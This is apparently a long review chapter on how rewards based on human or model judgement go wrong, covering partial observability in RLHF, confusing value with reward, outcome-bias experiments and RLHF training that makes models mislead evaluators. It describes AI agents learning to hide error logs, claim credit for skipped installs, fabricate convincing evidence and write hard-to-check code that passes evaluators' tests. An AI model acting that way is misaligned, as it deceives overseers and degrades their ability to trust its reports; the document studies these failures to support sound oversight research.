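The recalibrated judge's average score over both policies is 0.49, which equals the share of answers that are right. But the judge still rewards the second policy's behaviour more, because it can't distinguish an answer that looks right and is right from one that only looks right. Recalibration corrects the overall level of the scores, but the judge would need to be able to tell these two kinds of answer apart to compare the policies correctly.

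### A person who sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF does when the people making the comparisons see only part of the model's work. In their model, the policy produces a sequence of events $s$, and the person sees an observation $o$, such as a log file. Several different sequences may produce the same log. The person has a belief $B(s' \mid o)$ about how likely each sequence $s'$ is, given the log, and values the log at

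$$Q_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, Q(s')$$

The person then compares two logs by the Bradley–Terry formula, using these values in place of the true ones. But the training program assumes that the person saw everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore infers a return function equal to $Q_{\text{obs}}$ plus a constant, and the best policy under that function is the one with the highest average $Q_{\text{obs}}$. Lang and colleagues call this average $J_{\text{obs}}$ and the true average quality $J$.

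They split the person's mistakes in two. The overestimation error $E^+$ is the amount by which a sequence looks better than it is, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error $E^-$ is the amount by which it looks worse. They then define two failures, each relative to some reference policy:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error is higher than the reference policy's and it also looks better, meaning that its $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher.
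- A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is lower than the reference policy's but it is actually worse, meaning that its $J$ is lower.

Overjustification is the less familiar failure. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets with an adviser for an hour each week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour for planning, but spends all of it going over the work in detail. The adviser learns more about last week's work, but the research suffers.

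Their main theorem concerns a policy that is optimal according to RLHF but not in fact, compared with one that is optimal in fact but not according to RLHF. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any sequence, $E^+ - E^-$ equals $Q_{\text{obs}} - Q$, so averaging over a policy's behaviour gives

$$\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^- = J_{\text{obs}} - J$$

RLHF favours a policy that looks better than the truly optimal one but is actually worse, so the right side is larger for that policy. The left side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

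The theorem assumes that each sequence always produces the same log and that training finds the best policy for the rewards it infers. It also assumes that people choose according to expected value under their beliefs, which Lang and colleagues describe as optimistic. The theorem doesn't limit the size of the loss. The definition of "deceptive" requires only that false beliefs become more common and that the policy looks better, so the term doesn't imply intention. The theorem also covers direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

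### Hiding the error message

In one of their worked examples, an agent has to install drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip, and the person sees only the log. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA (the software that runs computations on the chip) with normal logging, or try it with a command that suppresses error messages. A successful CUDA installation looks the same in the log with or without the command. If the agent hides a failure, the log shows only the drivers, as if the agent had stopped after installing them.

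Installing the drivers is worth 1. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, a failure that appears in the log subtracts 5, and a hidden failure subtracts 6. The table below shows two cases. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and a person who sees a log with only the drivers thinks there is a 50% chance that it hides a failure. In the second, CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the person thinks there is a 90% chance that such a log hides a failure.

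| What the agent does after the drivers | True value, first case | Apparent value, first case | True value, second case | Apparent value, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | **1.0** | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA, errors logged | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Tries CUDA, errors hidden | 3.0 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent should try CUDA and log any errors, but RLHF trains it to hide them. When a log shows only the drivers, the person thinks the result is equally likely to be 1 or −5, which averages −2, while a visible failure scores −4. Hiding a failure, a form of deceptive inflation, therefore gains the agent 2 points even though it makes the true result 1 point worse. The agent stops benefiting only if the person believes the chance that such a log hides a failure is more than five in six, because the log then looks worse than an admitted failure.

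In the second case, CUDA is so likely to fail that the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But if the person strongly suspects that the log left by stopping conceals a failure, RLHF trains the agent to attempt the CUDA installation with full logging. This is overjustification, in which the agent does worse work to show that it hasn't hidden anything. When the chance of success is below one in three, RLHF chooses wrongly at every level of suspicion, because hiding errors always looks better than stopping. It sometimes produces a visible success and otherwise leaves the same log.

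The same thing happens in a second example, where an agent installs the Python package NumPy. A successful installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a long log, which the person would rather not read. With a 50% chance of success and a small penalty for the long log, the agent should install NumPy quietly. If the person thinks a silent log is more than 30% likely to mean success, RLHF trains the agent to skip the installation and get credit for it anyway. Below 30%, RLHF trains the agent to produce the long log. Lang and colleagues ran both examples with a simulated person, and the learned behaviour switched where the theory predicted in all but four of the NumPy settings. They also give a case where a policy conceals bad luck or gives up reward to reveal good luck, so an information gap can distort training even over things the policy didn't cause.

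In these examples the person's beliefs don't change when the policy does. Lang and colleagues prove that $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$ if the person knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, because such a person could work out every policy's correct average score without looking at any logs. They call these assumptions unrealistic, and meeting them would still not be enough for ordinary training. Training rewards individual outputs, and this person, like the recalibrated judge, would score each policy correctly on average but still give the same score to two outputs that look identical. In one three-action example, they show that no pattern of answers to the comparisons would lead RLHF to the best action, because the person can't distinguish it from a worse one.

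### Working out what the overseer believed

The direct remedy is to give the overseer the missing information. Christiano notes that if a model copied a picture it was looking at, the developers can show the overseer that picture. This is much harder if the model memorized the picture during training. One could train the model to explain its work, but an honest explanation will sometimes lower its score. Developers can also show the overseer an action's simulated consequences before asking for a score, a method called hindsight simulation. Lang and colleagues mention mixing a few resource-intensive evaluations based on full information with many easier ones based on partial information.

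Another approach is to leave the overseer uninformed and reinterpret the feedback. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, illustrate this with OpenAI's simulated robot, which held its hand between the camera and the object. If the developers know that the evaluators believed the robot was grasping the object, they can treat the approval as evidence that people value grasping. They can then reward the robot only when it actually grasps the object.

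Lang and Forré describe each piece of behaviour by its features, the properties the overseer cares about, and assume that its total quality is a weighted sum of these. The overseer receives an observation, forms a belief about how strongly each feature is present, and scores the behaviour by applying the same weights to that belief. The developers know the scores and beliefs, and solve for the weights.

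With pictures, the features are "original" and "copy", and the unknown weights are the worth of each. An overseer who thinks that any given picture is equally likely to be either, and who scores it 0.6, has told the developers that

$$0.5\,w_{\text{original}} + 0.5\,w_{\text{copy}} = 0.6$$

Weights of 1 and 0.2 fit this equation, but so do 0.6 and 0.6, or 0 and 1.2, and the last pair would reward copying. More pictures of the same kind won't show which pair is right. If the developers also show the overseer one copy next to the picture it came from, and the overseer scores it 0.2, then the second weight is 0.2 and the first must be 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1. The developers then know how much an original is worth, although the overseer has never seen a picture that was certainly original.

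In general, too, the scores determine quality up to an ambiguity, which is the set of changes to the weights that would alter the quality of some behaviour without changing any score. A belief model with no such ambiguity is called complete. A model is complete if the features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted combination of the overseer's beliefs about the observations. In the example, "certainly original" is twice the even-odds belief minus the belief "certainly a copy". Prior knowledge can also remove ambiguity, for instance if the developers know that a reward should stay the same when the whole scene shifts to the left.

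Lang and colleagues had tried an earlier version of this idea on their installation examples, in four settings where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action. Accounting for the person's beliefs led to the right action in three, though they attribute one of these to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors. A successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the person's choices reveal only the average value of the two outcomes. A reward function that assigns an enormous value to success with errors hidden therefore fits the choices as well as the true one.

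In the main theory, the method requires developers to know the full set of features, how strongly each is present in any behaviour, what the overseer believes on seeing each observation, and the overseer's exact scores. To apply the weight on originality to a new picture, for example, someone has to be able to tell whether it is a copy. Such knowledge is plausible for an installation, where the software has a record that the person didn't see, but much less so for a mathematical proof that nobody can check. The developers must also be right about the overseer's beliefs. If the overseer thinks 20% of pictures are copies but the developers assume the overseer thinks 50% are, an ordinary picture will score 0.84 and the developers will infer that an original is worth 1.48 instead of 1. Lang and colleagues prove for their version that, when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the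 assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred quality.

Lang and Forré accept that nobody can write down a person's features and beliefs exactly, so they weaken the requirement. A substitute model is enough if it is complete and can represent every combination of true quality and feedback that the exact model allows. The second condition holds, for example, if a linear map translates the substitute's features into the person's in a way that agrees with the person's beliefs. They suggest building the substitute from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, because researchers already use linear maps to extract recognizable concepts from these. The work is theoretical, and they present this suggestion as preliminary.

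### Paying for prospects at every step

A judged reward can train the wrong behavior even when the overseer sees everything and estimates it perfectly. In reinforcement learning, a reward is what a single step earns, and a state's value is the total reward expected from that state on. Training maximizes the sum of the rewards. If the overseer's judgements are values but training uses them as rewards, the sum counts the same future success again at every step.

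The research assistant's chance of a correct forecast rises from 50% to 70% when it finds a company's official filing. An overseer asked after each step how well the research is going will reasonably answer 0.7 from then on. If the training program adds these answers up, an assistant that spends ten more steps tidying its notes earns 7 points, while one that submits its forecast immediately earns 1 point at most. If the program instead rewards each change in the overseer's estimate, as in the forecasting theorem, tidying the notes earns nothing, and the rewards add up to the final estimate minus the first one, however long the assistant works.

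Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a little of this confusion can ruin a policy. In their example, the reward per step is 0 in an ordinary state, $-1$ in a halfway state, and a large $M$ in a goal state. From the ordinary state, an attempt to move on to the halfway state succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. From the halfway state, the agent can stay or move to the goal, and from the goal it returns to the ordinary state. The best policy always tries to move on.

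Let $M$ be 100 and $\epsilon$ be 1%. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. The halfway state has a value of 97 relative to the ordinary state, and the goal has a value of 99. These values are close because an agent that is halfway is one step from the reward, so someone who judges by prospects will see almost no difference between the two states.

Marklund and colleagues define the degree of confusion, $\beta$, by supposing that the learned reward $\hat{r}$ mixes the true reward $r$ with the value $V$:

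$$\hat{r} = (1 - \beta)\, r + \beta V$$

up to a change of scale and a constant. With $\beta$ at 5%, the halfway state has a learned reward of 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 97, or about 3.9, on every step. An agent that stays there earns 3.9 per step by the learned reward, while one that keeps cycling through the goal earns about 1.0. Training therefore teaches the agent to stop halfway and remain there, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst that any policy can get. In this example, anything above about 2% is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, the same thing happens once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

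Learning from comparisons can produce this confusion because people consider what is about to happen when a clip ends. Under the usual formula, someone comparing two clips in which a robot never reaches the treasure should be indifferent, but people prefer the one in which it gets closer. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single steps according to the reward so far plus the value of where the step ends, standard reward learning recovers the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, it recovers a mixture of reward and value.

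Something like this happened in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to use a ladder to get a key. An agent trained with a reward model learned from people climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Climbing the ladder was useful only for reaching the key, but the reward model rewarded the climb itself. Designers who write rewards by hand have made the same mistake. In a 1998 experiment that Marklund and colleagues recount, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to a goal, and the cyclist learned to ride in circles around the goal.

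Marklund and colleagues expect trouble mainly where the real goal is hard to revisit and a promising but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on people's choices between transcripts of professional therapy. Therapists often begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for about a minute, and the reward model learns to score this highly. Because a cured patient stops coming and generates no more reward, the policy with the highest reward might keep prompting one-minute successes and never move on to the longer ones that lead to a cure. However, their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect their exact definition of confusion to be too strict for real reward models.

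### When the judgement is a comparison

Taking the future into account in a judgement can be harmful or harmless, depending on how it is done. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) suppose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available. Standard reward learning then recovers an approximation of the optimal advantage, which is the value of taking an action and continuing optimally, minus the value of acting optimally from the start. It is zero for the best action in any state and negative for every other action.

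An agent that uses the exact optimal advantage as its reward still learns the right behaviour. Its highest possible reward in any state is zero, which it gets by taking the best action, so it gains nothing by waiting. In the halfway state, staying put has a negative advantage because it delays the goal. Knox and colleagues also found that agents learned faster from a learned version of the advantage than from the true reward, since each step's reward shows whether that step was good. Rewarding agents on a judgement of where each step leads can therefore teach them better than rewarding only the final result.

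The approximation can bring the problem back. Comparisons between clips of equal length reveal only differences in reward, so adding the same constant to every step fits the data equally well. If the constant makes the best action worth +0.1 instead of 0, an agent can collect unlimited reward by going round in a loop. If it makes the best action worth −0.1, every extra step lowers the agent's total, so the agent favours whatever ends the task soonest. Knox and colleagues predicted that the loop with the highest total reward would determine which kind of error appeared. They tested this in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid worlds with simulated preferences. In 75 runs, maximising the sum of the learned advantages led to different performance from choosing the action with the highest advantage at each step. They correctly predicted which method did better in 73 of those runs.

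One partial fix is to include clips that continue past the end of the task, with zero reward for each extra step. This determines the constant and moves the best action's learned reward closer to zero, though not all the way. A simpler fix is for the agent to choose the action with the highest learned advantage, without summing the judgements over time, much as short-horizon approval training rewards each step on the overseer's judgement alone. Knox and colleagues point out that chatbot developers already do something similar, because they usually treat each reply as a separate task and ignore rewards from later turns. This may help explain why RLHF has worked so well on chatbots despite its unrealistic model of how people choose. Agents trained on reward summed over many steps don't have this protection.

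Developers can also try to separate the two quantities when they learn the reward. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), describe a method that scores each clip by the rewards within it plus the value of the state where it ends, and learns a reward function and a value function together from people's choices. If it works, the value function accounts for the benefit of reaching the top of the ladder, and the reward function gives reward only for getting the key. But Marklund and colleagues warn that perfect separation may be too difficult, and their three-state example shows that even a little value left in the reward function can be enough to ruin a policy. An actual-quality reward given only for getting the key avoids the confusion, but the agent gets no signal from it until it first reaches the key.

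## Experiments on judging a decision after its result is known

Under the informativeness principle, an overseer who knows what the policy did and what information it had should ignore the result when judging the decision. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people can do this by showing them a decision, everything the decision-maker knew, and the result. People generally let the result change their judgement.

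### Grading the doctor after the operation

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to grade 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. Each student graded this decision twice, far apart in the questionnaire, once when told that the operation succeeded and once when told that the man died from it. The average grade was 0.85 when he lived and −0.05 when he died.

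Across seven pairs of this kind, a good result added 0.70 points on average. Students gave the successful version the higher grade in 44% of pairs and the lower grade in 9%. They graded the rest equally, often because they remembered their first answer and repeated it, so the design probably understates the bias. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the result should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had still graded successes higher, as had all four students who believed they had ignored the results.

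Twenty students is a small sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and analysis, then repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). Each person saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an answer they had given to another version.

| Who decided | Average grade after success | Average grade after death | Gap in standard deviations | Same gap in 1988 |
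|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

The last two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the experiments had different designs, but the bias clearly appeared again in the larger one. In 1988 nearly every student who was asked thought the result should be ignored, but in the replication only 44 people thought so, and the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant that the result should definitely count. Even those 44 graded the decision 0.75 points higher when the man lived. Aiyer and colleagues had no group that graded the decision without learning the result, so their data can't show whether success inflates grades or failure depresses them.

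### When a bad result is real evidence

The people who wanted the result to count had a reasonable case, because a result can be evidence of how careful someone was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful surgeons lose 8% of their patients and careless ones lose 16%, and that a judge thinks a surgeon is equally likely to be either. One death raises the probability that the surgeon is careless from 50% to 67%, while one survival lowers it only to 48%. A judge who reacts strongly to a death and hardly at all to a survival may therefore be reasoning well.

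Baron and Hershey accept that a result can legitimately affect the verdict when the decision-maker knew things that the judge doesn't, and that it can teach both of them about the odds in similar later decisions. They add that results are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. An overseer facing an information gap is in this position, such as the doctor who can't see whether the health assistant opened the medication list. An experiment can demonstrate a bias only if it removes these reasons for looking at the result.

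A later experiment replaced medicine with gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could have had inside knowledge. In one gamble, a man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, 40 people rated the decision to gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

In another experiment, Baron and Hershey returned to medicine but told people that the physician knew nothing they didn't, that nothing more could be discovered, and that other staff performed the operation. They also discarded ratings from anyone who thought the result should affect their ratings. A good result still raised the remaining ratings by 2.9 points on the same 60-point scale, and predictions of the physician's future competence by 3.4 points out of 100. These effects are modest and much smaller than those in the roulette gambles.

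In the last experiment, students imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for them both, and that each of them would get $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was ordinary and the other had an unknown mix. In one condition, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is poor, but not after a red one, so the classmate who lost was the better decision-maker. Of the 29 students who read about wins, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

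People may not believe an experimenter who tells them that they know everything relevant. Baron and Hershey concede this, but reply that disbelief without a good reason would still distort the judgement. People also have less reason to doubt the experimenter in the roulette case than in the hospital case.

### Paying and punishing for luck

Economists have repeated the test with real money instead of hypothetical grades. In *Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019), one player, the agent, could pay to raise another player's chance of winning a prize. The second player, the principal, could then spend money to punish the agent. The principal saw exactly how much the agent had paid, so the result of the draw added no information about the agent's effort. Principals still punished bad luck as heavily as a drop in effort of 1.4 standard deviations. When they had to decide before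 learning the result, their punishments responded twice as strongly to effort.

Few principals tried to protect themselves from this bias. When looking was free, nearly 90% looked at the result before deciding on a punishment, and 30% did so when they had to pay. Agents understood the bias better. When they could decide whether the principal saw the result first, they were almost twice as likely to reveal good luck as bad. Outsiders with no stake in the prize punished bad luck just as much as principals did, so disappointment at losing can't fully explain the bias.

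Brownback and Kuhn think beliefs about character are part of the explanation. They showed other people one agent's effort and luck in a single round and paid them for accurately guessing the agent's average effort over all rounds. Bad luck lowered the guesses as much as a drop of 0.25 standard deviations in observed effort would. Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013), in *Why Blame?*, found that principals blamed an agent for how a lottery came out even when the agent had chosen a safe asset instead. They explain this as a habit carried over from ordinary life, where other people usually have some influence on results.

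Studies outside the laboratory have found similar results. Brownback and Kuhn cite a 2001 study of executive pay by Bertrand and Mullainathan. By their summary, it shows that competent but unlucky chief executives are more likely to be punished for market shocks than incompetent but lucky ones. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Lefgren, Platt and Price on professional basketball coaches, who were more likely to change strategy after a loss even when the loss was narrow and uninformative. Field data can't show for certain what the judges knew. A company's board sees only part of what its chief executive does, and may reasonably treat profits as evidence about the rest. The coaches' behavior is harder to justify, since a narrow loss gives almost the same information about a strategy as a narrow win.

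### What a policy would learn from biased grades

These experiments measured ratings, payments and punishments, and nobody trained a policy on them. The effect of such training would depend on the form of the bias. Suppose an overseer grades each decision fairly and then adds 0.7 points if it succeeds. An action that succeeds 70% of the time gets an average bonus of 0.49, and one that succeeds 60% of the time gets 0.42. The better action gets the larger average bonus, so a policy trained on these grades still learns to prefer it on average. The overseer has in effect mixed some actual-quality reward into the judged reward, which makes the grades noisier.

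Rewarding results can favour the worse decision when the overseer's reaction to a result is out of proportion to how much the result matters. Suppose a doctor looks back the next morning and asks only whether the health assistant made the right call for the man with the tight chest. Nine in ten such men have heartburn and, in hindsight, should have stayed in bed. If the reward is 1 for a call that was right in hindsight and 0 otherwise, telling these men to stay in bed gets an average reward of 0.9 and sending them to hospital gets 0.1, although staying in bed does more than twice the expected harm.

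People judge a decision partly by what the rejected option would have produced. When the man in Baron and Hershey's gamble took the certain $200, participants rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. The economist Loewenfeld designed an experiment to study the danger of such comparisons. Agents choose between two lotteries on a principal's behalf, and the principal sees the choice and the result before deciding whether to pay a bonus. One lottery is clearly better overall but pays less than the other in most possible states of the world.

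An example with three equally likely states shows how that can happen (the amounts are invented):

| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | $1 | $2 | $3 |
| Worse | $2 | $3 | $0 |

The better lottery pays $1, $2 or $3 and the worse one pays $0, $2 or $3, but the worse one pays more in two of the three equally likely states. Loewenfeld's model predicts that biased principals can end up paying agents to choose the lottery they themselves like least. A human agent might still choose the better lottery out of regard for the principal, but reinforcement learning would push a policy towards whichever choice earned more bonuses.

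### Comparing clips by results or by decisions

When people choose between two clips in RLHF, what the training program infers depends on what it assumes they are comparing. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, set out two possibilities. The standard assumption is that people add up the reward within each clip, which gives its partial return. For clips $c_1$ and $c_2$,

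$$P(c_1 \succ c_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t} r_t^{(1)} - \sum_{t} r_t^{(2)}\Big)$$

where $r_t^{(1)}$ is the reward at step $t$ of the first clip and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The alternative is that people compare regret, the shortfall in a clip's decisions:

$$\text{regret}(c) = \sum_{t} \big[V^*(s_t) - q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

$$P(c_1 \succ c_2) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(c_2) - \text{regret}(c_1)\big)$$

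Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the expected total reward from state $s_t$ with the best possible play, and $q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the expected total after first taking action $a_t$ and then playing as well as possible. Because $q^*$ averages over everything that might happen next, luck doesn't affect the regret. Regret therefore measures the quality of a decision rather than its results, which are what partial return measures.

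A game from their proofs shows the difference. A player can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. On average, the gamble is worth 0.5 if the prize is 11, which makes it the right choice, and −0.5 if the prize is 9, which makes it a mistake. The table gives the chance that a person prefers the first clip in each pair.

| Pair of clips | Partial return, prize 11 | Partial return, prize 9 | Regret, prize 11 | Regret, prize 9 |
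|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble that won, against safe option | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 62% | 38% |
| Gamble that lost, against safe option | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 62% | 38% |
| Gamble that won, against gamble that lost | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 50% | 50% |

Someone who judges by regret treats the lucky and unlucky gambles alike, and prefers both to the safe option only when gambling was the right choice. Someone who judges by results gives almost identical answers in the two games. Without slips, the answers would be exactly identical, and no amount of data would show whether the policy should gamble. Slips help in principle, because people make more of them when two clips are closer in value, but here they would be rare. By the formula, the person would choose the safe option over a winning gamble about twice in 100,000 comparisons when the prize is 11 and about 12 times when it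 is 9.

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to steer a delivery van around a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The workers then compared short clips of the van. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, including any who preferred hitting a sheep to missing it, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

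Regret predicted these choices better, with an average loss of 0.57 on held-out comparisons, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to giving people's actual answers a typical probability of roughly 57%, 54% and 50%, so neither model predicted individual choices well. When Knox and colleagues trained policies on small batches of the comparisons, the policies reached near-optimal driving more often with the regret model than with partial return. With large batches, they always reached it with either model.

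However, the effect of every move in the van task was certain, so a clip could end badly only because of bad driving, not bad luck. Regret fit people's answers better because they cared about where the van started and ended up, as well as what it earned on the way. Their answers don't show whether they would have forgiven a good driver for an unlucky crash, and the experiments on outcome bias suggest they would have done so only partly.

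Knox and colleagues suspect that people can express either kind of preference, depending on their training and how the question is worded. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores steering people towards whichever model the training program assumes. Judging by regret is also harder for the overseer, who has to recognize good decisions on sight. In a field the overseer knows little about, the result may be the only thing they can judge.

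### Language models that learn from a stroke of bad luck

Language models now do much of the grading in training, so it matters how results affect their judgements too. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites two relevant studies. Almeida and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment on legal responsibility and found that knowing the result affected language models' judgements much more than people's. Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found that models' clinical judgements shifted when the models were given a patient's complete timeline, including what happened later. Both studies concern hindsight, which can affect judgements by changing how likely a result seems to have been, whereas Baron and Hershey held the odds fixed to isolate the effect of the result itself.

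Nakayashiki's own experiment also holds them fixed, but tests agents that write themselves lessons from past runs. It uses 256 invented worlds, each with a routine task, such as sending invoices, and two tools that differ only in reliability. In a log of the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool, the better one works 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%. A scripted earlier run uses one of the tools, and the experimenter decides whether it succeeds or hits a temporary error. A model then writes a lesson from that run, following instructions from ReasoningBank, a published method for giving agents a memory. A fresh session of the same model is given the log, the earlier result and the lesson, and names the tool it will use first in the next run.

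One more failure should hardly affect the choice of a tool with 202 successes in 240 runs, since it lowers the success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%. Nakayashiki also built the worlds so that no single further result could make the worse tool the better choice. Across 11 models, however, the model named the worse tool in 11.6% of sessions that included a lesson written after a chance failure of the better one. It did so in 0.4% of sessions that instead included an irrelevant note or a lesson written after a success.

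The control sessions also knew about the failure, and they correctly gave it almost no weight. The damage came from combining the news of the failure with a written interpretation of it. In one world, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a lesson that advised switching to the other backup tool, within the same run, if the first one failed. The next session took this as a reason to begin a new run with a tool that had worked 196 times out of 365 instead of one that had worked 309 times. Nakayashiki didn't test repeating the news of the failure without advice, so some of the effect may come from repetition.

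A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect. The model named the worse tool in 0.4% of sessions that held a lesson from such a run, compared with 0.3% of sessions that held an irrelevant note. One possible reason is that ReasoningBank has separate instructions for successes and failures. After a failure, the model has to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which presupposes a fault even when the failure was due to chance. After a lucky success, the log still contains evidence against the worse tool.

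The objection that results are evidence partly applies here too. In half of the worlds, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. In the other half it didn't, so a model could reasonably treat a tool's recent failure as evidence that it might still be broken. The lesson's effect was 18.1 percentage points without the statement and 4.2 points with it, and only the 4.2-point effect is clearly a mistake.

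The results also varied widely between models. After a chance failure, with the lesson in memory, GPT-6.1 Sol and two of the Claude models (Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) always stayed with the better tool, while DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the worse one 28% of the time and Qwen 3.8 Max 39%. A developer choosing a model to grade decisions would have reason to run a test like this first, although it doesn't test grading itself. The lessons were also only text in a memory, so no model's parameters changed.

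Nakayashiki tried two remedies. One added a note asking the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand. The other used the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and invited the writer to say so if nothing needed to change. The table shows how often the models named the worse tool.

| Earlier run | Irrelevant note | Standard lesson | Lesson with added note | Lesson from neutral instruction |
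|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool, succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better tool, failed | 0.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |
| Worse tool, succeeded | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Worse tool, failed | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Asking models to judge the decision instead of the result removed about a third of the errors. Changing an instruction that presupposed a fault removed about three quarters. Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4. Every failure in the experiment was temporary, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model given either change would still notice when a tool had really broken.

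## Training experiments in which the overseer can be misled

An overseer who grades work before seeing its results can be misled by work that only looks good, and training gives a policy thousands of chances to learn how to produce such work. To measure this effect, experimenters choose tasks with known correct answers, train the policy only on the overseer's approval, and then compare its work with those answers.

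### More approval without more right answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind with real people as the final judges. In one task, a small language model read a passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the other task, a model wrote programs to solve problems from APPS, each of which has about 34 tests that a correct program must pass.

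Live human ratings were too expensive for training, so Wen and colleagues used three substitutes. For the reading task, one reward model imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments, and another had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' replies. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This rule imitated student programmers in a pilot study, who ran an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program. Passing the two easiest tests correlated with people's ratings at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between one person's ratings and another's. Full correctness correlated with people's ratings at only 0.49.

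People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
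|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The readers in the first row ended up doing worse than chance, which would give an error rate of 50%. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by eye, so the students relied on their own tests, which it had become good at passing. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but often failed the evaluators' first tests.

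Wen and colleagues also trained policies with actual correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and people approved wrong outputs much less often than after training on the substitutes, but overall approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the policies were not rewarded for better explanations, and readers often answered that they were unsure.

The programming result is less clear evidence against basing reward on an overseer's judgement, because the reward there came from running tests on the program. Models can apparently learn the same tricks from incomplete tests as from a hurried judge.

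### When the policy can't find the right answer

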